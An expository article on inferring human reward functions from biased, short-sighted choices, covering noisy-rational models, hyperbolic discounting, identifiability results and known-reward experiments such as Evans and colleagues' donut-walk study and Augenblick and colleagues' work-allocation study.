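# Learning reward models from human experiments that capture biased and short-sighted choices

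## How a reward function is inferred from imperfect choices

In reward learning, an artificial intelligence system infers what people want from what they do or say they prefer, then takes the result as its goal. Researchers turned to this approach because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and no one has a formula for doing either well. A system could copy people instead, but it would repeat their mistakes and have little to guide it once its surroundings changed.

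Choices are imperfect evidence of what people want, because people misjudge odds, put off work and overlook distant consequences. Each choice depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it, and an observer can't separate the two from the behaviour alone. Controlled experiments help because an experimenter can fix what participants want, typically by paying them for points, and then study the mistakes they make.

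### The parts of a decision problem

In a small game that illustrates the terms, a player can take a prize of 3 points within reach or walk four steps down a corridor to a prize of 10 points. Picking up either prize ends the round. The player takes the 3 points.

The *state* is where the player stands and which prizes remain. An *action* is a step or a pick-up. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is to the player, and a *policy* is what the player does in each state, as a probability for each action. A *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. From these parts one can compute the value Q of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation defines it:

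Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward function, T is the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all such states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Nothing in the corridor depends on chance, so the calculation is short. Picking up the far prize is worth 10 to a player standing on its square, 10γ one step earlier, and 10γ⁴ at the start. Without discounting (γ = 1), walking to the far prize is worth 10, compared with 3 for taking the immediate prize. With γ = 0.9, the walk is worth 6.6.

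The *planner* is the procedure, including any biases, by which a person turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest Q-value. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call a person irrational if, for at least one reward function, the person's planner returns a policy with less than the maximum expected value.

In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), an observer sees behaviour, assumes a planner, and searches for a reward function that would have led that planner to behave that way. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for a perfect planner, but found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a perfect player who does not discount and takes the 3 might value the far prize at 2, 0 or minus 50. To choose among these reward functions, they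 used a rule of thumb, picking the one that sets the observed policy furthest apart from its rivals. The general problem is *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour would not do so.

### Noisy-rational choice

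Real people do not always take the best action, so most work on IRL assumes a planner that makes errors. In *noisy-rational choice*, also called Boltzmann or softmax choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ):

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person's choices approach perfection. Suppose the player in the corridor chooses once between two whole plans, worth 3 and 10, with β = 0.1. She chooses the plan worth 3 with probability exp(0.3) / (exp(0.3) + exp(1)) = 1.35 / (1.35 + 2.72), or 0.33. At β = 1 she would choose it in fewer than one round in a thousand.

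Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula by assuming that a person accepts results that fall short of the best by some average amount and otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. β is smaller when the shortfall is larger.

They also describe how an observer learns from a choice. The probability of a candidate reward function after the choice is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the choice under that function. Suppose the observer considers two candidates equally likely, with the far prize worth 10 to the player under one and 1 under the other. The player takes the prize worth 3 instead. The probability of the low-value candidate rises from 50% to 62% if the observer assumes β = 0.1, and to 99.9% if the observer assumes β = 1. The choice is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the observer's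 assumption about how prone the player is to error.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a player is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

### From choices to a reward model

The same formula covers a person who judges behaviour instead of producing it. Jeon and colleagues treat the two cases as differing only in the set of options. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses, implicitly, among all the courses of action open to her. Someone who compares two recordings chooses between those two. If R(A) is the total reward in recording A, the formula becomes

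P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

With β set to 1, the formula is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues used it to train a *reward model*, a learned estimate of a reward function. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked the better one in each pair. A neural network scored each moment, and the sum of the scores over a clip served as R. Training adjusted the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single judgement is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the rater's answer. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

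Raters might compare a clip of a player taking a nearby 3-point prize with one of a player walking to a 10-point prize farther away. If the reward model scores the clips at 3 and 10 and a rater prefers the nearby prize, the loss is 7.0, compared with 0.69 if the model scored them equally. Training on that choice therefore raises the nearby prize's score or lowers the farther one's. If two in three raters prefer the farther prize, the fitted scores differ by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, regardless of how many points the prizes are worth.

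Christiano and colleagues' only correction for human error was to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. Their formula does not discount later rewards, but they note that one could instead infer the rater's discount function.

The Bradley-Terry model remains the usual starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard basis of reward models. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common link between preferences and rewards, and includes a temperature parameter that plays the role of β. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to a new purpose, improving a system's learned model of how its surroundings behave. Recent work therefore still uses the assumption from early IRL that people err at random, in no particular direction.

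### Four explanations of one choice

Suppose an AI agent watches the player take 3 points when 10 were four steps away, then steers her through the next round on the same board. Where it should steer her depends on why she took the 3 points.

Perhaps the far prize is worth less than 3 to her. The near prize might be a biscuit and the far one a book she has no use for. The agent should then fetch the biscuit, even if the book is at her feet.

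Or she may want the 10 but discount it steeply. With a discount factor of 0.7, the far prize is worth 0.7⁴ × 10, or 2.4, at the start. An agent that treats the discounting as part of what she wants will also fetch the 3. If a shortcut reduces the walk to three steps, the far prize is worth 3.4, and the agent will fetch the 10 instead. An agent that treats the discounting as a mistake will head for the 10 with or without the shortcut. Her choice doesn't show which treatment is right.

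Another possibility is that she looks only three steps ahead. In that case, she never considered the reward of 10, though she would be glad to get it. The agent should then plan further ahead than she does and lead her down the corridor.

Finally, the choice may have been noise. At β = 0.1, without discounting, she takes the 3 a third of the time even though she prefers the 10, so the agent should again choose the 10.

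*Myopia* can mean either steep discounting or a short *planning horizon*, the number of future steps a person takes into account. Chan and colleagues model the two separately. In one version they lower the discount factor, so the weight of a reward shrinks smoothly with delay, but a large enough later reward can still outweigh an immediate one. At a factor of 0.7, for example, anything above 12.5 points at four steps outweighs 3 points now. In the other version they stop the Bellman calculation after h rounds, so rewards within the horizon count in full and those beyond it count for nothing, however large. They count the present action as one round, so a player who sees three steps beyond it has h = 4. Hyperbolic discounting, under which preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, is different from both.

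Both forms of myopia are *systematic biases*, meaning errors in a predictable direction, whereas noise averages out over repeated choices. A player with β = 0.1 would take the 3 ten times in a row about once in 60,000 attempts, but a player with a horizon of three steps would do it every time. An observer who assumes the short-sighted player's errors are noise will wrongly conclude that she does not care for the 10, and more data of the same kind will strengthen that belief.

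Assuming the wrong bias is no safer than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI agent acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

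### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

Watching the player in more situations can show why she chose as she did, as long as the list of possible explanations is short. If she ignores the far prize even when it is placed next to her, she does not want it. If she walks three steps for it but not four, she is probably short-sighted in one of the two senses. But the list is short only because someone chose what to include. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the planner may be anything at all.

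They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person does in every state, which no real observer does. The observer must split this policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that p, applied to R, yields the policy. Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. An agent cannot avoid the problem by hedging, either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its *regret*, the value it loses by not acting optimally, is at least half of the worst regret possible.

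This ambiguity differs from the one Ng and Russell found. Watching a perfect planner in enough different environments would remove most of theirs. The rewards could still be rescaled or have a constant added, but neither changes which behaviour is best. Armstrong and Mindermann show that watching a person in more environments need not help when the person's rationality is unknown.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd, and the game shows how absurd:

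- A fixed policy with zero reward. The player takes the near prize as a reflex and cares about nothing. An agent that accepts this account has no reason to do one thing rather than another.
- A rational planner with a reward function made to measure, which gives 1 point for whatever the player in fact does and 0 for anything else. The agent takes the 3, because taking the 3 is what she does.
- An anti-rational planner with the negative of that reward function. She hates doing what she does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. The agent makes sure that she never does it again.

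The minus-sign trick also works on sensible accounts of her choices. Suppose she likes points and plans three steps ahead. An account in which she dislikes points and plans three steps ahead for the outcome she likes least predicts exactly the same moves in every game. An agent that accepted this second account would keep her away from both prizes.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, choosing the simplest pair that fits, does not rule out the absurd pairs, though it usually rescues inference from results of this type. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The absurd pairs add only a few lines to that program, so their complexity is at or near the minimum. The sensible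 pair, they argue, is longer because it has to record how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the shift seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of human planning must contain such facts and must also class them as errors, which the policy does not do.

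The weakest part of the case is the claim that the sensible pair is longer, which is a conjecture. A description can hold more information than the behaviour it generates and still be the shortest way to generate it, as the laws of physics together with a starting state may be for the history of the universe. If human behaviour comes from something like a reward function and a planner, the sensible pair might be the shortest after all. But that would not rule out the pair with the signs reversed, which is longer than the sensible one by little more than a double negation. Such a small difference cannot give much confidence about whether people like or dislike what they pursue.

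On this view, inferring a reward function also requires a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply. People share many such premises, since they often agree on who is being foolish.

### What payment adds

Chan and colleagues explain that they simulated irrational people because they could not rely on asking participants to report their own reward functions. The experimenter would need to know which biases had affected the reports, and identifying those biases was the original problem.

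The alternative is a *known-reward task*, an experiment in which payment or instructions fix the reward, so researchers can count departures from the best play as errors. The method comes from economics. In classroom markets at Harvard, which he described in print in 1948, Edward Chamberlin gave each student a card showing what a good was worth to them as a buyer or cost them as a seller. Vernon Smith set out the theory for using payment to fix the reward, which he called induced value theory, in *Experimental economics* (1976).

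Let M(a) be the money that a participant earns by action *a*, and u(M) what that money is worth to her. If she always prefers more money to less, the action that maximises M also maximises u(M), so the experimenter knows the best action without knowing anything else about u. This holds only if choosing takes no effort and participants care only about their own earnings. The argument also ranks the options without showing how much better one is than another, so a β measured in points, or any conclusion about how people handle gambles, depends on each further point being worth about as much as the last.

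Suppose now that an experimenter pays the player for her points at the end of the session. The far prize can no longer be worth less than 3 to her, if she cares about the money. Points collected early and late reach her at the same moment, so she has no reason to discount them either. Taking the 3 is an error of 7 points, and the question is what kind of error. Changing the distance and the size of the far prize answers it:

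| Planner | 10 points, four steps away | 10 points, three steps away | 13 points, four steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.7 | takes the 3 | walks | walks |
| Planning horizon of three steps | takes the 3 | walks | takes the 3 |
| Noise, β = 0.1, no discounting | takes the 3 in 33% of rounds | takes the 3 in 33% of rounds | takes the 3 in 27% of rounds |

Payment also fixes the scale of the reward, which can't be determined from choices alone. If the player shows no sign of bias and takes the 3 points in a third of the rounds, when the other option pays 7 points more, β is about 0.1 per point.

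The experimenter can then use the measured planner to infer the reward in a task where it is unknown. Suppose a player who plans three steps ahead takes a snack beside her instead of heading for a tool four steps away. An observer who assumes noisy-rational choice would treat this as evidence that she values the tool less. If the observer knows her horizon, however, the choice reveals nothing about the tool's value, because the tool was too far away for her to consider. The observer would need to see what she does when the tool is three steps away. One of Shah and colleagues' algorithms follows this order, learning the planner before the reward.

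None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because the experimenter brings in a normative assumption from outside the behaviour, that participants care about the points. Taking the reward as given rules out the account on which the player cares about nothing and the accounts that reverse her likes and dislikes. But the assumption can be false. A player who finds the game dull may take the 3 to go home sooner, and an experimenter who records this as a short planning horizon has mistaken a preference for an error. This problem is more likely when participants are instructed but not paid, since the experiment then relies on them adopting a goal merely because someone asked them to.

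The other assumption is that people err in the same way elsewhere. The inference logically requires this assumption, because a planner that matches every paid round but does anything at all outside the laboratory also fits the data. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task, and so have different biases. A player who plans three steps ahead in a corridor with two prizes may do the same in a larger maze, but it is much less clear that an AI agent can learn anything from this about how the player saves for retirement.

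## Inferring preferences from a walker who gives in to temptation

If someone smokes every day but wishes she didn't, an observer who assumes noisy-rational choice will conclude that she wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this case to argue that an observer needs a model of planning that allows for temptation. They built one, used it to interpret short walks through an imaginary town, and asked people to interpret the same walks. Most work on reward inference still doesn't use such a model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL alongside its counterpart in economics, and their framework for both assumes that a person maximises expected reward with a constant discount factor.

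### Hyperbolic discounting

A person with a constant discount factor may be impatient, but her preference between two dated rewards doesn't change as the dates approach. Suppose she can have $100 on one day or $110 on the next. With a discount factor of γ per day, she prefers the $110 whenever γ is above about 0.91. This holds whether the first date is today or a month away, because the extra wait multiplies the value of both rewards by the same number.

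Hyperbolic discounting replaces that factor with 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how strong the discounting is. Evans and colleagues give the example of $100 and $110 with k = 1 and the delay in days:

| When she chooses | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, between today and tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |
| Today, between day 30 and day 31 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |
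| On day 30, between day 30 and day 31 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

The first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, while the thirty-first reduces the remaining value by only about 3%. Someone who discounts this way can therefore plan to wait for a larger, later sum, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. According to *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a large literature finds that people discount money hyperbolically, although researchers have questioned whether choices about money measure attitudes to time at all.

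### Naive and sophisticated planners

The discount curve alone does not determine what a person will do, because her plan also depends on how she expects to choose later. Evans and colleagues use a distinction from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. A *naive* planner assumes that her future self will rank the options as she ranks them now. A *sophisticated* planner knows that her future self will be as impatient as she is today, and plans accordingly.

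Both planners use the same recursive formula for the expected utility of an action *a* in state *s*, imagined from d steps away:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β · EU(s, a, d))

Here U is the reward function, E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′, and β is the rationality coefficient, which Evans and colleagues write as α. The planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), and the sophisticated planner draws it from P(a′ | s′, 0). Both discount the resulting reward at d + 1 because both judge it from the present.

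In the money example, a naive planner thinking ahead to day 30 puts d = 30 into the choice formula and expects to wait for the $110. A sophisticated planner puts in d = 0 and expects to take the $100. When the time comes to act, d is 0 for both planners, so only the sophisticated one predicts her own behaviour correctly.

### Two walks to lunch

The town is a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and D2 is just off the shortest road to the café. Alice takes that road, but turns off shortly before the café and eats at D2. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the café.

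Alice's walk makes little sense for a planner without the bias. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, which was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. Hyperbolic discounting can explain her walk. Suppose, for illustration, that a donut is worth 6, the café is worth 11, and k = 1. D1 is 6 steps from the start and D2 is 7. The café is 9 steps away by the short road and 11 by the detour, and the turning for D2 comes after 6 steps on the short road.

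From the start, the café is worth 11/10 = 1.10 by the short road and D1 is worth 6/7 ≈ 0.86, so a naive planner sets off for the café. At the turning for D2, the donut is one step away and worth 6/2 = 3, while the café is three steps away and worth 11/4 = 2.75, so she goes to D2 instead. A sophisticated planner foresees that the short road would lead her to D2, which is worth only 6/8 = 0.75 from the start. The café by the detour is worth 11/12 ≈ 0.92, more than either donut shop, so she takes the detour.

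An observer can work backwards through the same arithmetic to infer Alice's preferences. Let the café's value be v, with a donut still worth 6. As a naive planner, Alice heads for the café rather than D1 only if v/10 exceeds 6/7, so v must be above 8.6. She gives in at the turning only if v/4 is below 3, so v must be below 12. She therefore values the café more than the donut, but less than twice as much. Beth's walk implies a narrower range, between 10.3 and 12, because she would have settled for D1 if v were lower and could have taken the short road without giving in if it were higher.

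In the original model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

### Inferring five things at once

Evans and colleagues treat k and the planner type as unknown. They consider a large set of possible walkers, each defined by the value of every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, the discount strength k, the noise level β and a planner type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). They start by spreading probability evenly over a bounded range for each quantity, then use the observed steps to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They restrict the continuous quantities to a grid of values so that a program can work through every combination exactly.

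If the donut shops are identical and Alice knows the town, her walk has only two possible explanations: she is very noisy or she is a naive planner. Beth's walk has an extra explanation if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. Perhaps she was on her way to eat noodles, found the shop closed and carried on to the café. This works only if she both likes noodles and believes the shop is open. If she knows it is closed, we can't infer from her walk how much she likes noodles.

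In a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues applied the method to a person who promises to comment on a friend's draft but never does. The work costs 1 and afterwards yields a benefit R on each day until a deadline, eight days after the start. A planner without the bias would do the work if six days of benefit outweighed the cost, so an observer who assumes such a planner must conclude either that R is below about 0.17 or that the delay is due to noise. A naive planner with k = 1 sees that putting the work off by a day halves its cost, which saves 0.5, and loses a benefit worth R/2, so she delays for as long as R is below 1. She will still make the promise if R is above about 0.4. She could therefore care about the friend several times as much as that observer would infer and still break the promise.

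### What people made of the same walks

In the first of three experiments, 120 participants in two groups interpreted Alice's and Beth's walks. They knew that the walker was well informed about the town, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated, from 1 to 3, the four explanations that people in a pilot study had most often come up with themselves. For Alice's walk, participants gave temptation the highest average rating, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the café being too far away. For Beth's, they rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of variety, a liking for the walk and an interest in the noodle shop. But the earlier walks had already made a preference for donuts unlikely, and the experimenters had suggested temptation to every participant.

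Another 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. Unlike the earlier participants, they saw no previous walks and could not rule out that the walker was mistaken about what was open. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. People mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Some thought, for example, that Alice didn't know about the closer donut shop or liked the other one better.

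The model also gave temptation a lower score, because temptation explains the walk only if the values fall in a narrow range. In the made-up example, a prior spread evenly from 0 to 20 puts about a sixth of its weight on café values between 8.6 and 12. Evans and colleagues report that the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations. Because there were only four categories, one of them "other", this agreement mostly means that few people offered an explanation the model could not express.

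In the final experiment, fifty participants judged what a walker actually preferred after seeing three of his or her walks. The walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, taking Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. When the researchers removed time inconsistency from the model, it favoured donuts and treated the detour as noise.

A person who prefers the café can still end up with donuts most of the time. If the detour in the made-up example were closed, Beth would go straight to D1, since the short road would lead her to D2 anyway. Alice would end up with a donut too, without planning to. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the same point with a simpler case, in which naive and sophisticated planners make the same poor choice for different reasons.

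Of the 50 participants, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points. But 7 points is only one standard error for 27 people out of 50, √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50). The 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 40% to 68%, and an even split lies well inside it. The result still counts against the idea that people simply tally choices, since nearly everyone should then have said donuts.

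The closeness of 54% to 59% means less than it seems to, because 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of belief. If all 50 participants had thought the café was 59% likely to be the favourite and had given the more likely answer, all of them would have chosen it.

### Human judgement as the standard

The walker in these experiments was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against. Agreement between the model and the participants is evidence that the model captures how people interpret one another, but not that it can recover what anyone wants, because the model and the participants may make the same mistake. For example, if most people who turn off for a donut simply no longer want to go to the café, both would wrongly infer a lapse of self-control.

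The researchers took human judgement as a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, because algorithms for learning preferences were still primitive. Kumar (2016) gives this reason in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project report for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. In their conclusion, Evans and colleagues call the paper a first step and name two priorities for later work: more realistic settings and alternatives to "using human preference inferences as a standard by which to evaluate algorithms".

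According to Kumar, the original plan was to use real-world data and compare the algorithm's conclusions with people's own judgements of their preferences. That would be a harder test, but it would still rely on self-reports, which Chan and colleagues object to because they have biases of their own. Researchers could also measure present bias in choices that participants make for themselves, as economists have done with paid work.

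However, human judgement may be the right standard for part of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can establish what counts as a mistake. Behaviour therefore cannot fully settle whether Alice's turn was a lapse or a change of taste, and participants who called it temptation were supplying an assumption that the behaviour could not.

### Two systems instead of many selves

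Under hyperbolic discounting, Alice ranks the café first at the start and the donut first at the turning, but the model does not determine which ranking an AI agent should serve. Evans and colleagues take her preferences to be the undiscounted values, which favour the café. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, replaces a different self at every moment with two systems that persist over time, a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own reward function.

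In his example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's reward is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. System 2's is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. The person chooses the action *a* that maximises

r₂(a) − ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where a* is system 1's favourite and ψ is the cost of self-control. The donut scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she picks the kale if ψ is at most 2. If she is ordering for tomorrow, each system discounts at its own rate and the limit becomes 2γ₂/γ₁. With Peysakhovich's values of γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 3.3. A person with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow, although neither system discounts hyperbolically.

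Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks by such a person on a grid containing both snacks, then ran IRL on the walks with different assumed planners. IRL with a rational planner inferred that the person liked donuts, since she ate one whenever she started close to it. An assistant relying on this result would offer her a donut when, according to system 2's preferences, she would be better off with nothing.

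He also fitted two versions of his own model. One calculates the cost of self-control as if system 1 will make every choice from the next step onwards, and the other uses what the person will really do. He calls these naive and sophisticated too. Each version recovered the right preferences from data that it had generated itself. When he fitted each version to the other's data, the sophisticated version still ranked the snacks correctly but the naive version did not. So assuming roughly the right kind of bias was not always enough, even in a simulation where the true rewards were known. He writes that it is still an open empirical question which version is closer to real people.

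Peysakhovich's main argument for two systems is that they give a clear test of whether an intervention helps someone, provided that system 2's reward function is what the person truly wants. But that condition is another normative assumption, and a person who enjoys donuts might reject it.

### What unlimited behaviour would reveal

Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that watching a person forever in one environment is generally not enough to work out what she should do if she discounted exponentially. This holds even if the observer knows her discount function, planner type and noise level exactly.

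In their example, a person at a gym's front desk decides whether to join. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. A reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). At the front desk, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change, so she buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated planner foresees it and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who sticks to her original plan and exercises.

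A noisy-rational person's choices depend only on the differences between the values of her options, so subtracting the same number from the value of every option in a state doesn't change her behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a naive or sophisticated planner, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q-values, calculated for that planner, differ only by such a shift. That is, Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s), where Φ may be any function of the state.

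For an exponential discounter, this is harmless if the AI agent uses her discount factor in the same environment, because the best option in each state stays the best. For a naive hyperbolic discounter, it preserves only the ranking that leads to her mistakes. A second gym-goer might value buying the membership at 1, exercising at −1, and both the benefits and going home at 0. At the desk, joining is worth 1 to her and leaving 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −1 and going home 0. These are the same values as before, so the two women behave identically at every noise level. Yet without discounting, the first does best by exercising, for a total of 13, and the second does best by buying the membership and going home. An agent can't tell from their visits which of them to encourage to exercise.

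Skalse and Abate show that the problem in the gym example arises in any environment where at least one choice affects which state comes next, unless the person's discounting over the first step matches the exponential factor intended for the agent. With k = 1, that factor would have to be exactly one half. Their proofs cover environments that end within a fixed number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, which can leave the value of an endless task undefined.

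The theorem guarantees that a rival reward function exists, but that rival may be implausible. Few people get their pleasure from the membership card, and an observer could test for this by offering the benefits without the exercise. The observer in Evans and colleagues' model assumes that only the restaurants have value, which rules out many rivals in advance. This assumption makes the inference possible, but it also excludes one of the explanations participants rated, that the walker takes the detour because she likes a long walk.

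Economists have studied the related problem of inferring the discounting itself from choices. They mostly use a variant of the hyperbolic curve that takes an extra fraction of the weight off everything after the present. A common approach assumes that some change affects a person's prospects but not her reward today, so any response to it reflects how she weighs the future. For sophisticated planners, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that the number of discount functions that still fit depends on how many periods or states the data cover. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) adds assumptions that leave only one discount function.

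*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) is more sceptical. Any estimate of present bias based only on when people choose to act may rest on assumptions about the detailed shape of the distribution of payoffs, and the paper argues that in most settings there is no convincing economic reason for those assumptions. Demand for commitment is more informative. Economists have long treated a willingness to restrict one's own later options as a sign of sophisticated present bias, and Beth's detour is such a restriction. Demand for commitment would not reveal Alice's bias, however, because a naive planner expects to keep to her plan and sees no reason to restrict her options.

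## Choosing between work now and work later

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) studied real people making short-sighted choices about their own time. Over seven weeks, participants at the University of California, Berkeley, divided tedious work between two dates, then could change the division on the day the first batch was due. The experiment shows how each participant wanted to divide the work a week earlier and whether they were willing to be held to that decision, but not how much they disliked the work.

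### Seven weeks of tedious work

In one job, participants copied rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking an on-screen keyboard, and a row counted if it was at least 80% accurate. In the other, they played Tetris until they had completed four rows. A task in either job took a little under a minute.

In Week 1, participants used sliders to divide each job between Week 2 and Week 3. They did this at five exchange rates, some of which favoured early work and some late work. At the middle rate, they had 50 tasks to split between the two weeks. In Week 2 they made the same ten decisions again without seeing their earlier answers, but now the earlier date was that same day. A computer then drew one of the 20 decisions, and the participant had to do the work it specified. Participants knew from the start that there was a 90% chance of it drawing a Week 2 decision.

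Participants who completed everything received $100 in Week 7, and everyone else received $10, so moving work between dates did not affect their pay. They also had to do ten tasks of each job every week before making any decisions. They therefore couldn't avoid logging on by moving all their work to another date, and they always made their decisions just after being reminded how tedious the work was.

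Weeks 4 to 6 repeated the procedure, but in Week 4 participants could also raise from 10% to 90% the chance that their advance decisions would count. This option was a *commitment device*, a way of restricting one's own later choices.

Of the 102 people who enrolled, 90 finished. The researchers lost one participant's data to a computer error and excluded nine whose answers did not vary in at least one week, leaving 80 for the main analysis.

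### The present-bias factor

Augenblick and colleagues used a simpler discount curve than the hyperbolic one. A cost or benefit today has a weight of 1, and one that comes k days later has a weight of

b · γᵏ

Here γ is the ordinary discount factor per day and b is the *present-bias factor*. When b = 1, the person discounts at a constant rate. When b is below 1, every delayed outcome loses the same extra fraction of its weight, whether it comes tomorrow or next year.

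Suppose b = 0.89 and γ = 1, and a participant can do 20 tasks next Monday or 22 the Monday after. Both dates are in the future, so she compares 0.89 × 20 = 17.8 with 0.89 × 22 = 19.6 and chooses 20. When Monday comes, the 20 tasks count in full while the 22 still count as 19.6. She now prefers to wait and ends up with two extra tasks.

In the experiment, participants could also split the work, which most people prefer because the fortieth task of the day is worse than the first. If e₁ is the number of tasks today and e₂ the number a week later, the model gives the total cost as

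(e₁ + 10)ᶜ + b · γ⁷ · (e₂ + 10)ᶜ

The 10s stand for the compulsory tasks, and c sets how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant. The researchers estimated c from how people responded to the exchange rates, and b from how their answers changed between Week 1 and Week 2. For both jobs together, c was 1.59, b was 0.888 and γ was almost exactly 1. Someone with these values who had 50 tasks to divide would plan 25 for each date. When the first date arrived, she would do 21.5 and leave 28.5 for the following week.

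The average change was smaller. Across all exchange rates, participants assigned 26.6 tasks to the sooner date when they decided in advance and 24.1, or 9% fewer, when they decided on the day. In almost a third of their allocations, they put all the work on one date, and a modest change in b may not alter those allocations.

### Why money can hide the bias

The same people also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, at interest rates from −1% to 43%. If they chose money today, they received cash before leaving the laboratory. The estimates for 75 participants with complete data show much less present bias than the estimates for work:

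| What participants divided | Estimated b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Greek transcription | 0.900 | 0.037 |
| Tetris | 0.877 | 0.036 |
| Both jobs together | 0.888 | 0.033 |
| Money, all delays | 0.974 | 0.009 |
| Money, three-week delays only | 0.988 | 0.009 |

The journal version of *Working over Time*, published in 2015, also reports very limited inconsistency with money and considerably more with effort.

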